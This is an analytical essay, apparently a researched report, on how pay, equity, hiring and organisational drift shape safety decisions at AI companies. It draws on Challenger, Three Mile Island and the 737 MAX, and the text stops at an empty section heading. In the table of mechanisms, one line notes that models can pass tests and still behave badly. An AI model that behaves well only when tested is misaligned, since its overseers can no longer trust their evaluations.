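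In the simple version of the model, someone on a flat salary does no work. Holmström and Milgrom therefore assumed that people do some work willingly. They showed that a flat salary can then be the best arrangement for a job with two tasks, even if the company can measure one perfectly, so long as the other is essential and the company can't measure it.

Many safety researchers also care about safety for its own sake, which changes how they divide their time. Suppose the first hour of safety work each week gives a researcher satisfaction worth 4, and each further hour gives 0.1 less than the one before. If the reward for safety stays at 2, a 40-hour week divides like this:

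| Reward for an hour of capability work | Safety hours if the researcher cares only about rewards | Safety hours if the researcher also cares about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any number | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could hire people for their conscience, keep every one of them, and still lose most of their safety work by paying more for other work. Anthropic's main defence against dilution is careful hiring, which doesn't protect it from this.

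Money can also weaken the conscience itself. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Day-care centres differ greatly from AI companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that a safety bonus would simply add to the motivation people already have.

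*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers a bonus of shares that grows if the company meets its safety goals over three years. Whoever measures safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. The chapter cites research on executives' bonuses for environmental and social goals, which found that boards set the targets so that executives nearly always meet them. Another problem is that some dangers may appear long after employees have received their shares.

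### Amoral drift

Market pressure and legal rules can weaken a company's social aims even if its owners want to keep them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named this "amoral drift" in 2017. They were describing a company with many small shareholders, most of whom would like it to behave well.

Suppose a bidder offers $110 each for shares worth $100, planning to raise profits by letting the company pollute. A woman who owns 100 shares would make $1,000 by selling, but would pay $50,000 to avoid being responsible for the pollution. If her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, that responsibility counts for about $5 in her decision, so she sells. If everyone reasons as she does, the bidder wins control of a company whose owners all wanted it to stay clean. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to keep the share price high and the bidder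 away. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise profit, whether or not there is a bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggested giving a founder or a charitable board enough votes to resist a hostile bidder. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, which would defeat a hostile bid. According to its prospectus, its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board.

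The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies have guarded against ordinary shareholders when the greater threat comes from employees and the technology companies that supply computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to both of these groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Like any investor, they want the shares to rise, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. Employees of most companies have some reason to dislike risky strategies, because they may lose their jobs if the strategy fails. AI researchers can easily find another job, so they have less to lose from a failed gamble, and their shares let them gain a great deal from a successful one.

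The chapter applies this to the letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023. It adds that, at the time, outside investors were pulling out of a purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The chapter describes its account as speculative.

Anthropic's employees may have even more formal power. The prospectus creates a special class of shares for them, with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz reads it as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but if Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule them are among those with the most money at stake. The company also chose these people partly for their concern about safety, so it isn't obvious how they would vote.

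### Does the frontier belong to companies that chase profit?

Some critics go further and argue that a company has to maximise profit to stay at the frontier, whatever its founders want. They reason that a developer needs the most capable models to attract good researchers and study the real dangers, and that only large technology companies and big investors can afford to fund those models. In the critics' view, these funders will back a more conventional competitor if they suspect the developer might refuse to release a product for altruistic reasons.

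If this is right, it hardly matters whether the leaders have read any organisational research. The best evidence for it is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion when it filed. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and about $79 billion of that went to the company before fees. Together, the cash and the sale proceeds would cover only about half of the leases. Customers or further investors have to provide the rest, and the company will still owe the rent during a pause.

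But the same share sale is evidence against the argument. Investors paid a record sum for shares in a company that gave them almost no control and told them in writing that it must balance their interests against a public benefit. Evidently they will accept a company that doesn't only maximise profit, as long as they expect it to grow. Profit and caution also sometimes overlap, as Daniela Amodei argued at Stanford, and Anthropic did hold back its Mythos-class model.

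It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a developer can't give up most of its revenue for long and remain at the frontier. It can afford to delay one model by some weeks or months. Funding an indefinite halt, which Raemon thought a careful company must be ready for, would be much harder.

### How beliefs can shift without anyone lying

There may be very little argument inside a company even when its interests conflict with its employees' fears, because the company can come to consist of people who don't see a conflict. The LessWrong post about responsible employees at irresponsible companies describes how hiring can select for people who think the risk is acceptable, and suggests several ways this can continue after they join.

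Employees can end up sorted into teams by how worried they are, without anyone planning it. An engineer who worries about a project asks to work on something else, which leaves the project to colleagues who think it is safe. A company can also gather its most worried employees in one safety team, where they mostly talk to each other and the rest of the staff seldom hear their arguments. If that team never gets enough money or computing power, its members may give up and leave.

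Dissenters also face a coordination problem. An engineer who refuses to skip a test may expect to lose the job and see a replacement skip it anyway. If all the engineers refused together, the company would have to run the test, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. According to the post, the company loses time and skill when it replaces people, so a single refusal achieves more than it seems to.

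Promotion could have a large effect because it happens repeatedly. Suppose half of a company's junior staff are seriously worried about the dangers of AI. Nobody marks them down for worrying, but they take longer to finish projects, so they are two-thirds as likely as their colleagues to get each of four promotions. Since (2/3)⁴ is roughly 0.2, there would be about one worried person for every five others after the fourth promotion, and worried people would make up only about a sixth of senior managers.

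The post offers these as possible mechanisms and asks people with inside knowledge which of them occur. An OpenAI employee who replied could think of only one person at the company who had arguably lost their job for acting on fears of extinction, and thought the circumstances were complicated. The employee said most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. That fits selective departure better than a purge, but it is one person's impression.

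Such explanations are also hard to disprove. If a company shows no sign of hiring or promoting people for their beliefs, a critic can still suggest that it does so more subtly, for example through "culture fit". A company could settle much of the question by asking its staff every year how dangerous they think its models are, and comparing the answers of those who leave, those who stay and those it promotes.

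People can also change their minds to suit their interests without knowing it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. One person in each pair played the injured man and the other the driver he was suing. Both could earn a bonus by accurately predicting what a judge would award. Those playing the injured man predicted much higher awards on average. When participants read the documents before learning which side they were on, the gap was much smaller, and the share of pairs who failed to negotiate a settlement fell from 28% to 6%.

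Employees of AI companies are in a similar position to the participants who knew their role from the start, because they read new evidence about the dangers already knowing which conclusion would suit their employer. Participants in the experiment showed the effect in roles they held for less than an afternoon. An employee's role lasts years and pays far more, but employees also know much more about the subject and hear from outsiders who disagree, so we can't infer from the experiment how biased they are.

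### What shares do to the people who own them

Employees of AI companies have had several chances to sell their shares. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff sold some to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* described plans for a similar sale at Anthropic. Dataconomy, citing Bloomberg, put its size at $5 billion to $6 billion.

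In its public offering, Anthropic sold most of the 980 million shares itself, at $83 each, while existing holders sold about 23.6 million, worth nearly $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Staff could also sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Based on NPR's estimate of employee holdings, that 10% would be worth an average of $4.4 million per person, though many will have far less.

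Unlike the bonuses in the multitask model, shares have little effect on how one researcher spends the week, but they give the whole staff a strong reason to hope that the company never has to pause training. If an extra year of capability work by someone with the average holding of $44 million raised the company's value by a thousandth of one per cent, their shares would gain $440, which is no reason to neglect safety. If a pause in training cut the share price by a fifth, the same person would lose $8.8 million.

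They also give staff a reason to avoid accidents, because a scandal that halved the share price would cost this employee $22 million. But they don't give staff a financial reason to prevent harm to other people that doesn't affect the share price.

Selling some shares weakens both motives. An employee who has made enough money to retire can object to a release without worrying about losing their income. The 2026 share sales may have made Anthropic's longer-serving employees freer to speak, while newer ones, whose shares are mostly unvested, still have a lot to lose.

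Anthropic's founders have tried to limit money's influence on them. Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in an October 2026 article on the company's share structure, and they can do so without losing their votes. A founder with $20 billion in shares would still keep $4 billion, which is a large incentive. Founders also still have a reason to want a higher share price, since the charities would then get more. A founder who badly wants to fund good causes might even find it easier to justify a risky release. Still, the pledge is good evidence that personal wealth isn't the founders' main motive. The other influences on belief would apply even to people who didn't care about money.

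### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI used equity more directly to influence what people said. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he was prepared to give up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would do the same, so the public probably heard from an unusual minority of those who had left.

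Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published 2023 company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within days, OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and told former employees it would not enforce the agreements.

Chief executives sign a lot of papers they haven't read closely, so Altman may well have been telling the truth. If so, he didn't understand his own organisation, since lawyers and managers had built a strong incentive for silence without his noticing. If he did know, it was a deliberate choice. Either way, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied with its approach to safety.

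### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years in total at the two companies, although the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggests that he spent all three at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would vest.

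Because he gave up his Anthropic shares, it is hard to accuse him of trying to profit from his warning. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but criticised it just as harshly. Mills noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. One early departure doesn't show that equity has little influence on people, and if most wait until their stock vests, it probably has a lot.

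Coxon was the best-known critic to leave Anthropic that year, but his evidence on safety was more favourable to the company than his posts suggested. He offered no example of the harm that critics say its incentives cause, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he may not have seen every decision about tests and releases.

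Some of Coxon's colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Selective departure should have left behind people who thought he was exaggerating, but at least some senior people there have kept their fears and are free to state them in public. We can't tell from the replies how common such views are, because people who disagreed had good reason to stay out of the argument.

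Dario Amodei replied five days after the resignation. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. The same day, he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down." But Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had just published an essay saying that a slower pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

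paddo concluded that agreeing with Coxon cost Amodei nothing and let him keep control. That is a little unfair, because Amodei may sincerely think that a halt by one company would only hand the lead to another. His company has acted consistently with that view. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but makes any further slowing depend on the rest of the industry. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

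So Anthropic seems to need its employees to believe that the danger would be greater if a less careful company took its place, not that the danger is small. Staff at rival developers can believe the same about their own employers, although only one company can be the most careful. The belief may be true of Anthropic, but it is so convenient for any developer that its staff should examine it more sceptically than most beliefs. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

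## Why do safety warnings lose force inside organisations?

Several Anthropic researchers have publicly described dangers in their own company's work, and the work has continued. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that catastrophes in other industries, such as Chernobyl, usually involve hazards that people knew about beforehand, even though they look like freak accidents. Researchers who study organisational accidents try to explain why warnings about such hazards changed so little.

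### The rubber seals on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas, the second as a backup. On that flight, the seals in one joint failed.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977. A test that year showed that pressure inside the rocket opened the joints slightly, although Morton Thiokol, the company that built the rockets, had calculated that it would close them. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA, recommended a redesign, but Thiokol thought the gap was harmless and NASA kept the joint.

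After the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the booster's O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody had expected the gas to reach the rings in flight. A year later NASA accepted that the backup ring might not work once a joint had opened. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a senior official signed an exemption from NASA's own rule requiring a backup.

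Two more rings burned on a flight in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held in a laboratory test. The margin was 0.005 inches, but NASA wrote in its problem log that the damage need not delay future launches. The damage had surprised everyone in 1981, but now it had an official limit, and anything below that limit counted as normal.

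According to the Commission's table, hot gas reached the seals on two of the first eight flights whose rockets NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15. A safety check may have made the problem worse. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by pumping in air, and the higher pressure they had adopted by 1984 probably blew holes in the putty that protected the seals.

On a space shuttle flight in April 1985, hot gas got past the main O-ring seal in a booster joint and damaged the backup seal. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who approved *Challenger*'s last flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

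The evening before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and a great deal of soot had got past its seals. Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F. A NASA official said he was "appalled". Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. During that time, one of them told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. No safety staff were on the call, because no one had thought to invite them.

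Lund testified that his company had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch, had the same impression. He had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the seals but still had no figures to offer. The physicist Richard Feynman, a Commission member, later told Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, since five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

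This is an extreme case of production pressure, in which the push to deliver on schedule shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. Barkett and colleagues describe the shift at NASA as gradual, but Lund and Boisjoly both said the demand for such proof was new that night.

The earlier flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still be safe about 38% of the time.

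### Did NASA's managers knowingly gamble?

The Commission's report gave many readers the impression that managers under pressure had broken rules and ignored their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this too, and chose the disaster as an example of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the documents changed her mind. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA records and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

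In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan examined three decisions that looked like serious rule violations and found that all of them had followed NASA's rules. At NASA a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception, but commission members had assumed that waiving a constraint meant ignoring it. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the rocket charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts throughout the shuttle programme.

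In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she identified a sequence that NASA repeated for years:

1. Engineers find damage and treat it as a possible sign of danger.
2. They officially record that the risk has increased.
3. They analyse the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk, often with a limit on how much damage is tolerable.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back, which makes the decision a precedent for the next one.

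Safety warnings can lose force through what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had themselves prepared the analyses that justified earlier shuttle launches. When several undamaged flights followed a damaged one, a repair seemed to have worked. Some damage seemed to come from an event that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed normal for the rockets.

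Senior officials were badly placed to notice because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from the people who decide, without anyone hiding it. Engineers might argue about a risk all day at the lowest level of review, but by the top level their thick packages of charts had been cut to two pages and the time to ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had been left out.

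Vaughan's best evidence against the rival "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly take the risk, is that NASA often delayed launches. It had postponed *Challenger* three times and the flight before it seven times, and the rocket engineers who objected to launching *Challenger* had once held up another launch for two months. Money still influenced what managers noticed. One told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on damaged O-rings, because NASA lost expensive rockets at sea when parachutes failed, while O-ring damage "didn't have serious economic consequences".

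When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point. The early warnings were also firmer than she suggests. She accuses the Commission of misreporting Ray's 1977 memo as calling the design unacceptable, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes the "no change" wording, and Ray drafted a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

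Vaughan's account explains the years before the Challenger accident better than the final night, when engineers recognised that the conditions were new and their managers overruled them. Vaughan thinks the same habits of thinking also led to that decision. Lund said he hadn't noticed the roles switching, which supports her view, although he had an obvious reason to say so.

In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of foam had damaged its wing. NASA had grown used to losing foam, much as it had grown used to burned O-rings, and Vaughan's *System Effects* found the same causes in both cases. The board that investigated the loss agreed with her, but its agreement isn't independent, because Vaughan had joined its staff and written a chapter of its report. She also notes that NASA always stopped flying to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but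 came to accept ambiguous ones.

### Why work moves toward the edge of safety

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explains why such changes tend to go in one direction. He pictures work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers cut costs to move work away from the first boundary, and staff find easier methods to move it away from the second. Both groups unintentionally bring work closer to an accident.

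People notice quickly if they are losing money or working too hard, but they often can't see how close they are to an accident, especially where there are several layers of protection. Suppose a factory produces 100 dangerous faults a year and has four independent checks, each of which catches nine faults in ten. One fault gets through all four about once in a century. With only three checks, one gets through about once in ten years. A manager who drops a check will therefore probably see several years of lower costs and no accident. If a manager elsewhere then drops another, neither will know why the factory can now expect about one accident a year.

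Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. He traced the disaster to people in different departments and organisations, who had made separate decisions about the ship's design, its loading, the harbour and the timetable. Each was trying to be efficient and couldn't see how the others' choices had reduced the margin of safety.

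A safety campaign keeps work away from the boundary of what is safe only while the campaign lasts, because the opposing pressures never stop. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary was and let them practise working near it. That is difficult when nobody knows where the boundary is, as with many of the dangers that concern AI developers.

Rasmussen's evidence came largely from accidents, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his ideas into a computer simulation, which drifted toward disaster as he described. The simulation shows that his reasoning is consistent, but it can't show how often real companies behave that way.

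### Why employees keep quiet

Some employees never voice their warnings. In a 2000 article on organisational silence, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken blamed this silence on managers who fear criticism and who assume that staff are selfish, that managers know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for bad news. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Morrison and Milliken proposed this theory but did not test it in the article. Three years later, with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers.

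In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, compared eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones recorded more drug errors, though she had expected fewer. A colleague who didn't know the figures then observed the units and found that nurses in some of them talked much more openly about mistakes. The better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more. So a company that reports few safety incidents may be careful, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

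In 1999 Edmondson published a larger study, of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She surveyed team members on psychological safety, the shared belief that a team is a safe place to take risks such as admitting a mistake, and observed and interviewed some of the teams. People who relied on each team's work rated its performance. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by asking for help and discussing errors, and the teams that learned more performed better. But the study didn't measure accidents, and she took the measurements at about the same time, so success may also have made teams feel safer.

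Fear may explain why others said so little, but it doesn't explain why Boisjoly's warning failed, because he spoke up repeatedly. Vaughan found that some engineers on the call had favoured launching and that the Commission never called them to testify, but Boisjoly remembered none of them arguing for a launch. Another engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure".

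An organisation can also receive a warning and neutralise it. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and responded by changing assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss and collapsed.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

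The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems are dangerous when they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one course doesn't disrupt the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would sooner or later have serious accidents however well people ran them.

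His main example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut the emergency supply and part of the core melted.

The operators might have avoided this mistake if someone had told them about an earlier incident at another plant. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but at low power and without serious harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo urging it to send its customers clearer instructions, but the company had not done so by the time of the accident. The valve failure fits Perrow's theory, but the neglect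 of the memo looks more like structural secrecy, which managers can do something about.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked how some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees danger can suspend flight operations. In fast-moving situations, decisions pass to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and treat small irregularities as warnings.

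These practices are impressive, but the Berkeley group picked organisations because they were safe, and less safe ones may have had similar practices. A carrier's crew also repeats the same operation thousands of times, while an AI developer changes its product every few months. The crew sees the result within seconds and has no competitor trying to launch aircraft first.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear arsenal, a hard case for Perrow because it had never caused an accidental war. If the Berkeley group was right, the records should have shown careful organisations catching small errors early, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. A wrongly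 wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

In that case a safeguard had created the danger. Sagan also found that military organisations played down their mistakes and learned little from them, and he concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. The Berkeley researchers could reply that no bomb went off by accident, which is what reliability means. We can't tell from Sagan's records how much of that was luck, but his method is good because he studied near misses in an organisation that had avoided catastrophe, rather than working backwards from a disaster.

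It is unclear where AI developers belong in Perrow's scheme. Their models are certainly complex. A company can stop a training run without causing damage, whereas operators can't always stop a reactor safely. But the company has much less time to step in once AI agents are acting quickly on other people's computers.

### From NASA and Boeing to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply four mechanisms from this literature to AI developers. Two are the production pressure and structural secrecy that Vaughan described. The other two are false assurance, in which people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety, and the erosion of independent oversight as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate.

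Their example of weak oversight is Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design to compete with Airbus, and wanted to avoid the expense of retraining pilots. It added MCAS to correct the engines' effect on handling, then gave the software more power during development and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers who objected.

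The 737 MAX is an awkward example for a paper that stresses honest mistakes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. Barkett and colleagues' own account is closer to calculation than to drift, since they write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure.

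The links to AI companies vary a good deal in strength.

| Mechanism | What evidence supports | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | AI developers compete hard and release models quickly | People who urge caution now have to prove danger |
| False assurance | Models can pass tests and still behave badly | Leaders treat each safe release as proof that the next will be safe |
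| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and complained publicly | Their warnings failed to reach the people who decide |
| Erosion of oversight | Companies write and apply most of their own safety rules | Outside oversight used to be stronger |

Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA. Of the four works they cite for this, three date from 2014 to 2018, too early to describe how today's companies decide on a release, and one of those three is a mathematical model of an imaginary race. The claim may still be true, but testing it would take evidence like Lund's testimony, from a meeting at an AI company where somebody asked for a delay.

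The resignations are also poor evidence of structural secrecy. A researcher who leaves because the company puts products first may have told its leaders everything and lost the argument. The company's control of its own rules is well documented, but regulators had no independence to lose, because AI developers started with almost no outside supervision. Laws that require audits would therefore be an improvement.

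Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They say that they have no "smoking gun", that engineers could measure a burned O-ring more easily than most faults in an AI model, and that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They doubt that awareness is enough while the structure stays the same, and admit that this is easier to say than to verify.

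### What disasters can't show

The most serious problem with the evidence on drift in safety standards is that it comes from organisations that had disasters. Suppose standards have slipped at 900 of 1,000 organisations, and ten disasters strike the 1,000 at random. On average, investigators would find drift in nine of the ten cases, even though it had no effect. To learn whether drift is dangerous, they would also need to know how common it is among organisations that never had a disaster.

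Barkett and colleagues partly concede this, but they also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to health care. The review examined how researchers had applied the idea, so it was bound to include studies by people who were looking for normalised deviance. It supports the view that drift is widespread, but if drift is also widespread among safe organisations, finding it at an AI company would be weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

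The argument on the night before *Challenger*'s launch went wrong in a similar way. When Boisjoly blamed the cold for the worst soot, someone replied that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Among the damaged flights, temperature seemed to make little difference. The Commission later plotted the damaged flights alone and then with the undamaged ones, which made the link with cold easier to see. In its table, all four flights with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with 10 of the 19 warmer flights whose rockets NASA recovered. Four flights is a small sample, but the comparison would have given Boisjoly a better argument.

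Vaughan's own rule is that researchers should explain a case fully before comparing it with others, because it may turn out to be an example of something else, as NASA did in her study. Nobody has yet explained an AI company from the inside in similar detail, so Barkett and colleagues are comparing too early.

They do propose a useful test. If a company is learning, changes to its safety policies should follow new information about safety. If it is normalising deviance, the rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Outsiders could check this against published policies, but the test can't distinguish drift from a deliberate choice. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause training, so the change would count as normalisation, even though the company's leaders announced the decision and defended it.

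### Safety culture is not a spare part

The sociologist Susan Silbey, cited in *Unsafe at any AUC*, says engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install. The paper argues that culture affects which actions people consider legitimate but doesn't ensure that anyone takes them. A company might appoint an official critic, for example, but in experiments, assigned devil's advocates had little effect when their colleagues knew they didn't mean what they said.

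According to the paper, permission to object also matters less than whether the organisation has agreed in advance that a certain kind of concern will decide the outcome, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. NASA came close to this on the night before the launch. George Hardy, the official who was appalled by Thiokol's advice, also said he would not launch against it. The contractor in effect had a veto, but gave it up after half an hour because its customer was unhappy.

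## Have organisational failures affected safety decisions at AI companies?

No inquiry has reconstructed a release decision at an AI company as the Rogers Commission reconstructed Thiokol's call with NASA before the Challenger launch. Leaks, statements from people who left and the companies' own accounts can show that a company sometimes worked badly, but they seldom show that a better-run company with the same rivals and the same knowledge would have decided differently.

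### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Researchers in this field need computing power because they test their ideas by training and probing models.

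Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI closed the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work then told Fortune that it had never come close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

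The pledge was vague enough to allow very different readings. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023, supplied every year for four years, would be about 5% of everything the company used in that time. A fifth of a single year's supply, spread over the four years, would be just over 1%. When US senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had always meant at least 20% for safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, since it expected many teams to contribute, but it also tied the computing power to controlling superintelligent AI, whereas "safety work" could include filtering ChatGPT's answers.

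Of all the cases here, this one looks most like organisational drift. A product team with a launch date needs chips this week, while research meant to pay off in four years can wait, so each refusal may have seemed sensible and the promise could have been broken without anyone deciding to break it. The research team may also have lost its best advocate when Sutskever largely stopped coming to the office after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. But OpenAI's leaders may instead have concluded that the research was worth less than they had thought. Their written replies to the team's requests would probably show which explanation is right. Nobody has linked the chip shortage to a particular release, so any harm lies in research that the team never did.

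### The teams OpenAI closed

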